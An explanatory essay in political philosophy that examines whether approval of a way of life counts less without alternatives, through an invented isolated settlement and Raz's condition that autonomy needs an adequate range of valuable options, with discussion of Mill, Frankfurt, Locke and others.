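# An adequate range of valuable options as a condition of autonomous endorsement

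## What does it mean to say that approval needs alternatives?

People often defend a way of life, or a whole society, by pointing out that its members approve of it. Some political philosophers object that this approval counts for less when the members could not have lived any other way. The objection has roots in late eighteenth-century liberal thought. Its best-known modern form draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz holds that autonomy, which means being to a substantial degree the author of one's own life, requires an adequate range of valuable options.

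An invented case clarifies the objection. A settlement of 10,000 people is far from anywhere else. Its houses are warm, its clinic is good and nobody goes hungry. Everyone works in the same orchards, belongs to the same congregation and raises children in the same kind of household, because there is nothing else there to do or join and nobody has the means to leave. No law forbids a different life and no guard keeps anyone in. In a private survey, 9,600 settlers (96 percent) sincerely say that they approve of their way of life. The other 400 do not approve. How much do those 9,600 answers count in the settlement's favour?

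### The terms

An *option* is something a person could do or become, given their abilities, means and society. The settlement's library may hold a novel about a sea captain, but no reader there has the option of becoming a captain. A person's *option set* is all the options open to them at a given time or over a stretch of life. A *life-path* is a long-lasting option that shapes much of a life, such as an occupation, a faith or a form of family. The settlers' option sets are not empty, since they can decide what to cook and whom to befriend, but they have only one life-path.

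*Endorsement* is a person's considered approval of the life they lead or the society they live in, so indifferent or resigned acceptance does not count. Endorsement is *autonomous* when it is given under conditions that make it the person's own and give it weight, but there is dispute over what those conditions are.

Philosophers use "autonomy" in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* ties it to the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act, and treats the ability to act on those desires as a matter of freedom. In that sense a settler might be fully autonomous, whatever lies beyond the orchards. The sense that matters here is authorship. According to Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), a life is more autonomous the more control the person has over it, and the more of its major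 decisions the person makes in line with their own deep commitments. This sense doesn't concern living independently of other people, Kant's idea of giving laws to oneself, or the metaphysics of free will. One of Enoch's examples of a person whose life lacks autonomy is someone who lives in the only place that was ever an option for him, as every settler does.

### Evidence, authority, ingredient

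Approval can be evidence that a life is good, it can give authority to an arrangement, and it can be part of the good life itself. A lack of alternatives threatens each of these roles in a different way and to a different degree.

The settlers know their life from the inside, but their 9,600 favourable reports are evidence that it is good only if fewer of them would have approved of a mediocre life. If people who know only one life-path nearly always approve of it unless it makes them miserable, then about 96 percent would have approved either way, and an outsider can learn from the survey only that the settlers are probably not miserable. Surveying a bigger settlement would not help, since every extra respondent would have grown up with the same gap in their experience. Alternatives would help, because people who have tried another life, or watched a neighbour try it, can compare the two,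 and when people who could leave choose to stay, their choice is some evidence that they value the life they have.

Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, makes the point about staying more precise, building on work by the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti. An observer who can see only what people do has more reason to believe that someone endorses an activity if that person could have done something else. Everyone in the settlement would pick apples whatever they thought of it, so the fact that they do is not evidence that they endorse it. But this argument concerns only the inference from behaviour to endorsement, and in the settlement the survey already establishes endorsement if people answered sincerely. The doubtful inference is from their endorsement to the conclusion that their lives are good.

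Approval can also have authority. A patient's signature on a consent form makes it permissible for the surgeon to operate, whether or not the operation is wise. Enoch traces this power to the value of autonomy, because people could not shape their own lives without being able to change, by consenting, what others may do to them. If that is right, the approval of people who do not shape their own lives has lost some of the basis for its authority, though perhaps not all, since Enoch allows that consent may keep part of its force even where autonomy is not at stake. In Enoch's plainest example, a robbery victim who hands over a wallet under threat, even enthusiastically, does not make it the robber's property.

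Nobody threatens the settlers, however. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a patient who is under no threat either. The patient agrees to a risky operation because films, schools and parents have all taught that only productive lives have value. The preference is real and the patient endorses it on reflection, yet Pettigrew thinks the consent is less than fully effective, because the patient's society has withheld what a person needs to make up their own mind, "such as access to alternative ways of thinking". This applies only partly to the settlement, because Pettigrew's cases all involve unjust social pressure and the settlement's isolation may be nobody's fault. He leaves open what to say about pressure from other sources.

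*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two cases from Olsaretti that challenge the view that missing options undermine consent by themselves. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave but stays because she knows she would die on the way. Wendy lives contentedly in a city inside an impenetrable wire fence. On Olsaretti's definition, an action is non-voluntary when the person does it because there is no acceptable alternative. Daisy therefore stays non-voluntarily, even though she is free to leave in the sense that nobody is stopping her. Wendy is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

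The 9,600 seem to be in Wendy's position. If they stay in the settlement because they are content, they stay voluntarily, despite the missing life-paths. Colburn adds a condition that some of them may not meet. A person's reasons depend on what they believe their options are, and someone who doesn't know there is more than one option is unlikely to be able to act voluntarily. Wendy's contentment may well make her staying voluntary, but it doesn't follow that she gave anyone permission to put up the fence.

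Approval is an ingredient of wellbeing on what Intropi calls the hybrid account. On this account, a life goes well through things that are objectively good and that the person also endorses. A swim in the lake, for example, benefits someone only if they have a positive attitude towards it. Some critics of the account hold that wellbeing is entirely objective. For those who accept the account, it matters that force tends to destroy endorsement, as Olsaretti argued. Intropi extends this argument to situations where people lack alternatives. For instance, someone whose relatives lock the room during the family Christmas may come to despise the gathering.

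This is a claim about how people tend to react, and 96 percent of the settlers have not reacted that way. Intropi considers a guest who does not know that the door is locked and enjoys the party as much as ever. He replies that such mistakes are limited in number and that a liberal state should not deceive people about their freedom. That reply is fair for his purposes, but it doesn't show that the guest's endorsement is defective. So a lack of alternatives harms approval in this role only if endorsement must be autonomous, and not just sincere, to count towards a good life.

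Steven Wall's *Autonomy and Options* explains why someone might think that approval needs alternatives. Wall imagines a person with hardly any significant options who is lucky enough to lead exactly the life they want, and would choose it if they could. This person still has no control over how their life goes, and Wall holds that control is part of leading a life on one's own terms. The example is persuasive about the lack of control, but it is less clear that this lack undermines the person's approval, which might be perfectly sound without control.

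We need to distinguish approval's role as evidence from its authority, because a remedy for a problem with one may not help with the other. Suppose outside researchers spent ten years comparing the settlement with a hundred other communities and found its people among the healthiest and most fulfilled anywhere. Their findings would mostly close the gap in the evidence, but nobody in the settlement would have gained an option, and the authority of their approval would not change.

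### The argument

The objection to the settlers' approval can now take the form of an argument:

1. A person's approval of a way of life carries full weight only if it is autonomous.
2. Autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options.
3. So approval without such a range carries less than full weight.

A *valuable option* is one worth taking up by some standard other than the fact that somebody wants it. An *adequate range* is a set of options good enough, in number, variety and quality, for autonomy. This definition makes it trivial that autonomy requires an adequate range, which is part of premise 2. But the claim that an adequate range contains more than one life-path worth having needs defending, and so does the requirement that the options be valuable. Enoch's chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz tied the value of autonomy too tightly to good options.

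Premise 1 is most plausible when approval is supposed to confer authority. It is less plausible when approval is supposed to serve as evidence, because good evidence requires comparison and honest judgement, and a person might have both while having little control over their own life. For example, an anthropologist who had lived elsewhere for years before being stranded in the settlement could report on it very well.

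Premise 1 is also about whether an act of approving is autonomous, while premise 2, as Raz and his followers understand it, is about whether a life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that "autonomous" can describe a whole person or something as local as a single trait or range of acts. A prisoner does not lead an autonomous life, but can give an independent and clear-eyed opinion of the prison. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why having too few life-paths makes a person's approval, and not only their life, less their own. One possible answer is that approving of a life, unlike assessing it, includes taking it on as one's own, which is hard to do with a life one could never have turned down.

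The settlers' restricted options weaken their approval but do not cancel it. As Enoch observes, people usually choose from a heavily restricted set of options. If every restriction cancelled approval, nobody's approval of any society would count. The settlement differs from an ordinary town only in degree, so the argument is useful only to the extent that it explains how much different restrictions weaken approval.

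### Humboldt and Mill on "variety of situations"

Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian political theorist, set out the thought behind premise 2 in a treatise on the limits of the state, written in 1791 and 1792. In the chapter *Of the Individual Man*, he argues that the true end of man is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers, which requires both freedom and "a variety of situations". Uniform surroundings hold back even the freest person. Humboldt also described a kind of oppression that restrains nobody directly but shapes the circumstances around people. Since variety results from freedom, and narrow circumstances can oppress, he was willing to treat the two conditions as in a certain sense one.

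Humboldt cared mainly about variety among one's neighbours, not about having many options to choose from. He thought each person can develop only some human powers at any one time, and shares in the rest by associating closely with people who have developed differently. The differences must be small enough for people to understand one another and large enough for them to admire what the other has. The settlers lack this variety as well, which is a separate loss, because people could have a hundred life-paths open to them and still all take the same one.

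An English translation came out in 1854, and John Stuart Mill drew on it in *On Liberty* (1859), taking his epigraph from the treatise and citing the two conditions twice in his third chapter. He put more weight than Humboldt on the act of choosing. People exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference "only in making a choice", he argued, so a person who does something merely because it is the custom gets no practice in telling what is best. Mill counted customs as evidence of what experience has taught other people. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or they may have read it correctly and the lesson may not suit the person now following it. The first doubt applies to the settlers' survey.

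Mill's other reason was that people differ. To get boots that fit, people need either a bootmaker to measure them or a warehouse to choose from, and Mill saw no reason to think that a life is easier to fit than a boot. By that reasoning, 400 misfits among 10,000 people with one life-path is suspiciously few. Either the settlers are remarkably alike, or many of them have come to prefer the only life available, which raises the worry about what philosophers call adaptive preferences.

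Mill wrote that variety of situations in England was "every day diminishing". People of different ranks and trades had once lived in something like different worlds, but now they read the same things, went to the same places and had the same hopes. He blamed political levelling, the spread of education, better communications, commerce and, above all, the power of public opinion. None of these is a prohibition, and most of them widened what an individual could do, so Mill was complaining that people's lives were converging even as legal and economic barriers fell. His evidence that convergence does harm is poor, since it rests mainly on a caricature of China as stationary for thousands of years.

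Neither Humboldt nor Mill was asking how much approval is worth. Mill did discuss approval given under narrow conditions in his remarks on Mormon polygamy. He condemned the marriages but ruled out forcible interference by the state because the women had entered them voluntarily. Enoch does not claim that this verdict was wrong, but he thinks Mill failed by treating the women's consent as settling the matter without examining the conditions that had shaped their wills. Wall finds in the passage two ideas of an autonomous life that Mill never separated. On the first, a person need only have autonomously chosen their life at some point. On the second, which Wall adopts, the person must keep making their own decisions about how to live. The settlers meet neither standard, because nobody offered them a choice of life-path at eighteen and none would be open to them at forty if they changed their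 minds.

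## What did Joseph Raz claim about options and autonomy?

Joseph Raz (1939–2022) described the argument of *The Morality of Freedom* as an attempt to restore the basic principles of Mill's liberalism. Toscano Méndez (2022), in *Autonomía personal y pluralismo de valores en el liberalismo de Joseph Raz*, finds the likeness in both writers' view that people need variety to direct their own lives. Raz explained this need much more fully than Mill did. He worked mainly on the philosophy of law, and Finnis, in *Joseph Raz*, a memoir for the British Academy, names the book as one of two influential early monographs. The book's account of autonomy fills chapters 14 and 15, which Enoch's *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* describes as extremely influential but rarely discussed in detail.

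### The conditions of autonomy

Raz held that to be autonomous, people need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans of some complexity, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation by other people. Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously* that the abilities belong to the person, the options to the person's surroundings, and independence to the person's relations with others.

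Raz treats independence as a separate condition of autonomy because people can have plenty of options and still lack it. Suppose a landslide cuts one engineer off from a job, and a blackmailer frightens another away from a similar one. Both have the same options left, but only the blackmailed engineer is living partly by someone else's will. For Raz, this makes autonomy "in part a social ideal", since it concerns how people treat one another. Wall agrees in *Autonomy and Options* that unjust interference can damage an option set more than an equal loss through bad luck. But he thinks the extra damage is small unless the interference comes from someone who matters in the person's life, such as a spouse or an employer.

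The settlement is a good test of the options condition because the settlers plausibly meet Raz's other two conditions. They can make plans, and nobody coerces or manipulates them. If they lack autonomy, it is because there is so little they can do or become.

Meeting all three conditions does not make a life autonomous. Raz distinguishes having the capacity for autonomy from using it successfully, and a person with every opportunity may still drift. Penner suggests that when the conditions hold, other people can reasonably ask, "What have you made of your life?" A settler could fairly answer that only one kind of life was available. Raz also expects autonomous people to commit to what they take up rather than keep every option open for as long as possible.

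### The Man in the Pit and the Hounded Woman

Raz explains the options condition through two imaginary people. The Man in the Pit is trapped in a hole for the rest of his life, with enough food and water to keep him alive. He still has choices. In Polanowska-Sygulska's (2025) retelling in *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II*, he can choose which side of his nose to scratch. The Hounded Woman is alone on a desert island with a ferocious animal that constantly hunts her. Staying alive takes all her energy, intelligence and physical strength, so she can never do anything else.

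The man makes choices all day, perhaps thousands of them, but they are all trivial and their effects soon pass. None of them affects what kind of life he leads. His case shows that having many choices is not enough for autonomy if they are all like this.

The woman's choices are important, since whether she hides in a cave or climbs a tree may decide if she is alive tomorrow. But she has to aim at survival, as almost anyone in her position would. She may show great courage and ingenuity in how she escapes, yet she has no say in what her life is about. So having important choices isn't enough for autonomy either.

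Neither story requires another person to be at fault. *Autonomy and Options* supposes that the man fell into the pit through bad luck and that nobody pushed or tricked him. He seems to lack autonomy even though he has a sound mind and independence from other people, which is good evidence for a separate condition about options. However, our reaction to the story might be partly a reaction to how miserable he is. Wall's lucky person from the previous section, who has hardly any options but leads exactly the life they want, is a clearer case because they lack control without being miserable.

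Raz's two stories are less helpful for judging the settlement. The settlers choose their friends, which is not a trivial choice, and they don't spend their days escaping from animals. Their lives fall somewhere between Raz's extremes and a life with many paths open, and the extremes alone cannot settle whether the settlers have an adequate range of options.

Raz held that an adequate range must include options that shape much of a life as well as small, everyday ones, with others in between. Without the larger options, a person has no say in the overall course of their life. The small ones matter because a person can choose that overall course and still control almost nothing in their daily life, as when a woman freely chooses her career and religion but her relatives decide what she eats, when she sleeps and whom she meets.

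The options must also be varied, and Raz thinks variety matters more than number. If the settlers planted forty more orchards, they would have forty more places to work, but the work would be the same everywhere. One fishing boat would add more to their range of options than all forty orchards. Raz offers a general test of adequacy, based on the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, but he doesn't say how many options everyone needs.

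### Why options depend on other people

A few determined settlers could build a fishing boat for themselves. Most life-paths are harder to add, because they depend on what Raz calls *social forms*, the shared practices and understandings that make a pursuit possible. Penner gives the examples of playing tennis and being a neuroscientist, which people in other times and places could not do. A brilliant person in a society without medicine could cut up brains and take notes, but would have no hospitals, colleagues or body of knowledge to contribute to. Similarly, the settler who has read the novel about a sea captain could build a ship, but he could not be a sea captain without ports, trade or a crew.

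Social forms also affect what a pursuit means to the people who take it up. Marriage today resembles marriage in earlier generations, but the partners may expect quite different things from it. Someone who wants a marriage that other people recognise as an equal partnership needs both a willing partner and to live among people who understand marriage in that way.

Even a hermit, who seems to need nobody, relies on other people's ideas about solitude and nature. *Autonomy and Options* gives the example of someone who, inspired by a book, plans to live alone in undisturbed nature for a long time, which Wall accepts could be worth doing. Wall thinks that a radically unconventional plan risks being senseless unless it is a creative variation on a familiar pattern. People can still be original by altering and combining the social forms they inherit, but they can't invent a whole way of life from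 nothing.

Floyd (2016), in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, explains that on Raz's view new practices can create new values, but only if these values are intelligible to people everywhere. A pursuit is therefore not worthwhile simply because a society practises it. Chess, for example, exists because people made up its rules, but a stranger who learns them can come to appreciate the ingenuity of a good game, and ingenuity was valuable before chess existed.

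If options depend on social forms, nobody can hand them out to individuals one at a time, as they could with food. Options are *collective goods*, which exist for one person only because they exist for many. Raz held that providing many such goods is part of what makes autonomy possible. He used this to argue against people who identify autonomy with a right not to be coerced, since the Man in the Pit could have that right in full and still lack autonomy.

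### Why there must be several good lives

Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good, so bad options do not help make a range adequate, even if they add variety. Suppose a gang of robbers moved in next to the settlement and offered to train recruits. A settler who turned them down and kept picking apples would have avoided doing wrong, but would not have chosen between two worthwhile lives. If there were only one good way to live, everyone's most important choice would be like this one. People who value autonomy therefore have to accept *value pluralism*, which for Raz is the view that there are many worthwhile lives and that no one person can lead them all.

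Some lives are incompatible because there isn't time for both, and others because they exclude each other by their nature. Floyd's example of the second kind is becoming a nun and becoming a mother. Penner adds the life of contemplation and the life of action, and points out that on Raz's view having to miss one of them isn't tragic, because either can be a flourishing life.

Raz also holds that many worthwhile lives are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. A small improvement shows how this is possible. Suppose that neither a life in nursing (N) nor a life in music (M) is better than the other, and let N+ be the same life in nursing with slightly higher pay, so that N+ is better than N. If N and M were equally good, N+ would also be better than M. But N+ may still be no better than M, in which case N and M were not equally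 good.

Incommensurability leaves people room to shape their own lives. If all lives could be ranked, a wise adviser could tell a young woman which of the lives open to her was best, and she would only have to follow the advice. When the lives are incommensurable, the adviser can rule out some poor choices, but reason leaves several lives open and she has to choose among them herself.

However, this argument shows only that people who value autonomy in Raz's way are committed to pluralism. It gives no independent reason to believe that pluralism is true. If the settlers' congregation teaches that theirs is the only good life, its members can consistently reject both pluralism and the ideal of autonomy that depends on it. Raz argues separately for incommensurability, but anyone who uses his options condition against the settlement must also defend that argument.

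Pluralism also explains why Raz doesn't require any particular option to be available. Citizens of ancient Athens couldn't become neuroscientists, but that didn't make them less autonomous if enough other worthwhile lives were open to them. No society could keep them all going, because social forms compete for people, money and time. A settler who can't be a sea captain lacks an adequate range only if nothing else open to him makes up for it.

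There is an important exception for people who are already committed to a way of life. Raz wrote that the longer and more deeply people are committed to their projects, the less able they are to abandon them and take up substitutes. Even if they could switch, making them do so would deny them the life they had chosen. When an orchestra closes, a child who might have joined it one day can find something else to do, but a fifty-year-old violinist who has played in it all her life loses far more.

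### Modern and traditional societies

Raz regarded autonomy as an ideal especially suited to the industrial age, and he did not think that everyone needs it to live well. In industrial societies, technology changes fast and workers move around, so people often have to learn new skills and adapt to new surroundings. The social forms of these societies are also built around individual choice. People look for their own jobs and spouses, and someone who waits for relatives to arrange both may well end up with neither. Raz wrote that in such surroundings "there is no choice but to be autonomous", because people cannot prosper in any other way.

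Raz did not think that a lack of choice made work or marriage worthless in societies whose social forms do not assume individual choice. Where children follow their parents' trade and families arrange every marriage, people can still do good work and have good marriages. Looking back on the book in 2016, he said he had wanted to avoid "the hubris of the moderns". Toscano Méndez explains that Raz meant the habit of treating valuable features of present-day societies as requirements for any decent society, whatever its historical circumstances.

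This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Raz to discount the settlers' approval. The settlement looks much more like a traditional society than a modern one. Raz would agree that its members lack autonomy because they lack options, which is premise 2 of the argument in the previous section. But on his view they might be prospering without it. He was not writing about the weight of approval, and his account doesn't directly support premise 1, the claim that approval carries full weight only if it is autonomous. If autonomy isn't needed for a good life in the settlement, a critic has to explain why it is needed for the settlers' approval to count fully.

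Toscano Méndez argues that the value of autonomy extends beyond modern societies. He thinks value pluralism gives autonomy a structural importance in any period of history, because a person's will and practical reasoning help shape any good life. This argument is persuasive where people must choose between several incommensurable lives, but weaker where only one life is open, because the will then has no such choice to make. He might answer that the settlers would be better off with more lives to choose from, but that would need a further argument.

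A harder case is a traditional community inside a modern society, such as a strict religious sect. Raz thought such a community harms its children if it raises them without the abilities and options that the wider society requires. But he was reluctant to recommend breaking these communities up by force, because members who had never developed a capacity for autonomy might be unable to lead a decent life outside. He preferred gradual change, with tolerance in the meantime as long as the community could still give its members a reasonable life. A person's options can therefore be inadequate even when trying to improve them quickly would do more harm than good.

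Polanowska-Sygulska argues that Raz's claim about the industrial age now looks anachronistic. She draws on Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which describes companies that collect data about people's behaviour to predict and steer it. Her worry is mostly about independence, since steering people this way is a form of manipulation. If she is right, autonomy has become harder to achieve. But to refute Raz, she would need evidence that people in modern societies can now prosper without autonomy, and she does not provide any.

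### The duty to provide options

Raz derives a political duty from the value of autonomy. He holds that political morality is mainly concerned with people's wellbeing, and that in modern societies their wellbeing depends on autonomy. Nobody can make another person autonomous, because people have to achieve authorship of their lives for themselves. But other people can secure the conditions for it, and Raz's principle of autonomy requires them to do so for everyone. Floyd lists three duties that follow: to tolerate one another, to help create the inner capacities that an autonomous life requires, and to provide everyone with an adequate range of options. Because most options depend on social forms that no individual could supply, much of this last duty falls on governments.

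In Chapter 15, *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), Raz limits how governments may promote autonomy. He accepts a version of the *harm principle*, on which the law may coerce people only to prevent harm. He also accepts perfectionism, the view that the state may act on judgements about which ways of life are good. He reconciles the two by having the state maintain the background conditions for autonomy and a plurality of good lives, without forcing anyone into a particular one. Philosophers have called him a "perfectionist liberal" ever since, but he rejected the label, complaining in his 2016 remarks that it placed him on a map that the philosopher John Rawls had drawn.

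The duty is extensive. Floyd quotes Raz as saying that small groups will often need "disproportionate support", and that people should not underestimate how severe the resulting redistribution may be. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, argue for environmental conservation on the grounds that people need an adequate range of options. Penner doubts that the law can contribute much. He thinks that it mostly regulates what society has already created, and that laws providing for schools or welfare presuppose a state that has decided to commit the resources.

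Raz accepts this duty but denies that anyone has a right to autonomy. On his theory, a person has a right only if their interest is important enough to put other people under a duty. He doubts that one person's interest could justify requiring a whole society to maintain the practices that an autonomous life needs. According to *Raz on the Right to Autonomy* (2011), this argument counts against almost every right unless Raz limits his account of rights in some way. But if he limits it in the traditional way, the account supports a right to autonomy.

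### Can reasonable people neglect the duty?

Floyd argues that Raz's own theory of practical reason leaves people free to neglect this duty and makes it likely that they will. When several options are incommensurable, a person may reasonably take up any of them, and decides according to their desires and goals. On Raz's theory, a man who loves opera and has no interest in other art forms makes no mistake in preferring opera to folk dance. It seems to follow that he makes no mistake in voting for the city to spend its arts budget on opera. Most of his fellow citizens will be just as indifferent to folk dance, since otherwise it would not be a minority art.

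Long-term goals make the problem worse because, according to Raz, a goal gives people stronger reasons the more time and effort they have invested in it. Floyd imagines a Muslim doctor who wants the government to fund hospitals and mosques. Most people in his country are Muslims who want the same kind of healthcare as he does, but a Christian minority prefers private healthcare. Everyone's goals depend on social forms, money is scarce, and each side has a great deal to lose. The majority will probably direct the money to its own institutions, and on Raz's theory it seems reasonable for it to try.

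Raz thinks that pluralism is often *competitive*, meaning that the virtues of one way of life tend to make people intolerant of the virtues of another. He thinks this is inevitable in a society with enough different ways of life for people to be autonomous, and it is one of his main reasons for thinking that people need a duty of toleration. But providing options demands more than toleration, because people have to pay for ways of life that they would rather see disappear.

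Raz's writings contain several answers. He thought people's own goals usually bring them roughly into line with morality, because they take these goals from the social forms around them. A teacher or a bus driver, for example, serves the community while pursuing a career. Floyd replies that caring about some people doesn't require caring about everyone, and may leave less for the rest. Self-interest might also give people a reason to keep more options going, since adults sometimes change their minds and their children may want lives the parents never considered. Floyd accepts this reason but doubts it would persuade most people to accept the upheaval Raz describes.

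Raz also held that respect for other people binds us whatever our goals are, and that it includes respect for the conditions that make valuable activities possible. Floyd thinks this conflates two kinds of respect. A duty not to destroy what others value, as the Taliban did when they blew up the Buddhas of Bamiyan, is plausible, but a duty to help pay for things that don't interest us is much less so. Floyd borrows an example from the philosopher Leslie Green, who sees no good reason why he should fund religious art he dislikes when he could be saving a wilderness he loves. In reply to Green, Raz granted that reasons of respect do not override all other reasons and are not always duties.

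A better reply is that the argument from autonomy supports only a duty to provide an adequate range of options, which need not include any particular one. Floyd takes the duty to cover every valuable practice that has devotees in the society, including graffiti-art centres and public show-jumping stables, and some passages in Raz's later essays encourage this reading. Under the narrower duty, the opera lover may vote against funding folk dance if the dancers have enough other worthwhile things to do with their lives. He may not vote for a second opera house if that would leave some people without an adequate range. He would then be choosing between more opera for himself and the chance of an autonomous life for someone else, and these need not be incommensurable just because opera and folk dance are.

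Floyd comes close to accepting this. He grants for the sake of argument that the value of other people can give us stronger reasons than our own goals do, but denies only that these reasons support the extensive duty he attributes to Raz. He suggests that a society could provide an adequate set of options through shared community centres, a national curriculum and an economy that generates plenty of money for charities.

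A drawback of the more modest duty is that it protects a minority's chapel or language only if losing it would leave somebody without an adequate range of options, or would take away a life that somebody is already leading. It also doesn't refute Floyd's prediction that people will neglect the duty. That prediction doesn't show that the duty is unreal, since people neglect many real duties, but it matters in a democracy. A reviewer of Floyd's article suggested that the duty might bind governments and not individuals. Floyd thinks this would change Raz's project significantly, and it would not remove the practical difficulty, because the opera lover and his neighbours elect the government.

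## Can a person be autonomous with only one way of life open?

Suppose Marta is one of the 9,600 contented settlers. She is forty, picks apples, sings in the congregation and has raised three children. She has read about other lives in the settlement's library, thought hard about her own, and approves of it. Nobody pressured her, and she did not talk herself into it for lack of an alternative. The only possible fault in her approval is that no other way of life was ever open to her.

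On Raz's account, Marta is not autonomous. But his Man in the Pit example is a poor guide to her case, because she enjoys her life and many of her choices matter. Several well-known theories of autonomy imply that she is autonomous.

### Standing behind one's desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act, while the other is glad of it and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt granted that the willing addict's will is not free, since he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt held that this addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he endorses the desire that moves him.

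Frankfurt later extended this idea from freedom to autonomy. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also argued that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and added that this identification must come about in the right way. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, explains that Dworkin's condition rules out coercion and manipulation. On this view, autonomy is a capacity to examine one's preferences and accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper values.

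Knutzen calls such theories *formal* because they put no limits on what an autonomous person may choose or value. They are the dominant kind, partly because they let philosophers call a life autonomous without first deciding whether it is good. Under these theories, Marta is autonomous however few other lives she could have led, because she likes orchard work, she is glad to be someone who likes it, and nobody interfered with her thinking.

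Knutzen tentatively defends a rival kind of theory, on which autonomy also requires the capacity to recognise and respond to genuine reasons. Marta may well have this capacity too, but it is less clear that she can always use it. If she saw excellent reasons to become a doctor, she could change her mind about what was worth doing, but she would still be picking apples the next day. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes autonomous agents as able to modify both their values and their conduct when they see reason to. Marta can freely modify her values, but she can change only the details of her conduct. A theory of autonomy can therefore ignore options only if it doesn't require people to be able to change how they live in response to reflection.

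### The locked room and other cases without alternatives

A much older argument for Marta's side comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes to find someone there he has longed to talk to, and he gladly stays, unaware that he can't leave. Locke held that the man stays voluntarily. The case of Wendy, who lives contentedly behind her fence, is a modern version of Locke's example.

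If autonomy required only acting willingly, Locke's case would settle the question in Marta's favour. But Locke used the case to distinguish acting voluntarily from being at liberty, and he thought the man stayed voluntarily without being at liberty to leave. The case therefore gives some support to both sides, since the locked door doesn't undermine the man's reasons for staying, but those reasons don't make him free to leave.

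Frankfurt devised a more elaborate case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). A man called Black wants another man, Jones, to do something, say rob a bank. Black can control Jones's decisions but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against the robbery. Jones decides to rob the bank for his own reasons, and Black never has to act. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black contributed nothing to what happened. Some critics reply that Jones did have a small alternative, since he could have begun to decide against the robbery, which would have triggered Black's intervention.

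Even if Frankfurt's example works, it shows only that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. Knutzen argues that autonomy entails responsibility, and that people are more responsible for their choices the more autonomous they are. If this is right, and if responsibility required alternatives, then autonomy would require them too. Frankfurt's example would block that argument, but it wouldn't show that people can be autonomous without alternatives, because a person might be responsible without being autonomous. Enoch distinguishes responsibility from autonomy for a similar reason. He thinks someone could be fully responsible for choosing a much less autonomous life, and suggests that we might see a cult member this way.

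Frankfurt's later work discusses a case closer to autonomy. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other than take his stand against the Church. Frankfurt thought that some people care about something so deeply that they cannot bring themselves to act against it, and that this necessity leaves them in charge of their lives because it comes from their own will. Most parents could not abandon their children, and we don't usually think this makes them less autonomous.

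This is persuasive about Luther, who would have recanted if he had cared less about his conscience. But Marta would be picking apples whatever she cared about, because the nearest town is too far away.

### What Marta does not control

In the original version of *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He later noticed that, by this definition, people could become free by giving up their desires, and a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want only what he allowed. He concluded that freedom depends on how many options people have, whether or not they want to take them.

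Defenders of formal theories can answer that the tyrant's training is manipulation, which they already rule out. But people can also shed their own desires, as the Stoics recommended. Suppose that Marta's neighbour Tomas longs to be a doctor and reasons himself out of the longing. If this makes him more autonomous, Berlin's objection applies, since Tomas has gained control over his life by giving up on part of it. If it doesn't, because the longing was his own all along, then he was already fully autonomous while his greatest ambition was impossible. By the same reasoning, a prisoner could be fully autonomous in his cell. A formal theorist may accept this, and a prisoner can be autonomous in the sense of having a mind of his own, but not in the sense of being the author of his life.

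The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka gives a more positive account of what alternatives add. *Autonomy and Options* quotes him as saying that a chooser both realises one option and blocks the others. Someone who could have been a lawyer, a farmer or a nurse, and who becomes a nurse, has also made it the case that she is not a lawyer or a farmer. She has therefore determined more of how the world turns out than someone who could only have been a nurse. Marta has made herself a good apple picker, but the settlement's isolation, rather than any choice of hers, kept her from being a nurse.

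Hurka's argument explains why an option can matter to someone who would never take it up. It shows only that a person who chooses among options exercises more agency than Marta does, not that she lacks autonomy altogether. It also has to be supplemented with Raz's point about variety, since a person who turns down nine identical jobs has rejected nine options without having much more say in her life.

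Wall's lucky person, who leads the life they want without having chosen it, further challenges the case for Marta. Wall describes this person using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen's *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). We can picture a council that studies every child closely and later assigns each one the life he or she would have chosen. A girl is sent to sea because she would have chosen to go. She has what Wall calls *counterfactual freedom*, but she has no control, since the council makes every decision. Sen thought this kind of freedom was worth having. A campaign that wipes out malaria, for example, helps people live as they would choose to, although none of them decides on the campaign. For Wall, counterfactual freedom does not make up for the missing control.

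The girl's life would have changed if her wishes had been different. Marta's life fits her wishes, but it would have been the same if she had wished for something else, so she lacks counterfactual freedom as well as control.

Someone who doesn't care about control may ask why its absence should count against a life they love. Wall's partial answer is that a lucky person who does value control lacks something they want, and agrees that having it would make their life better. For the person who doesn't value it, he relies on the openly stated assumption that autonomy benefits people whatever their attitude to it. Readers who think something can benefit a person only if they care about it have no reason to accept this assumption, so they won't be persuaded by the example.

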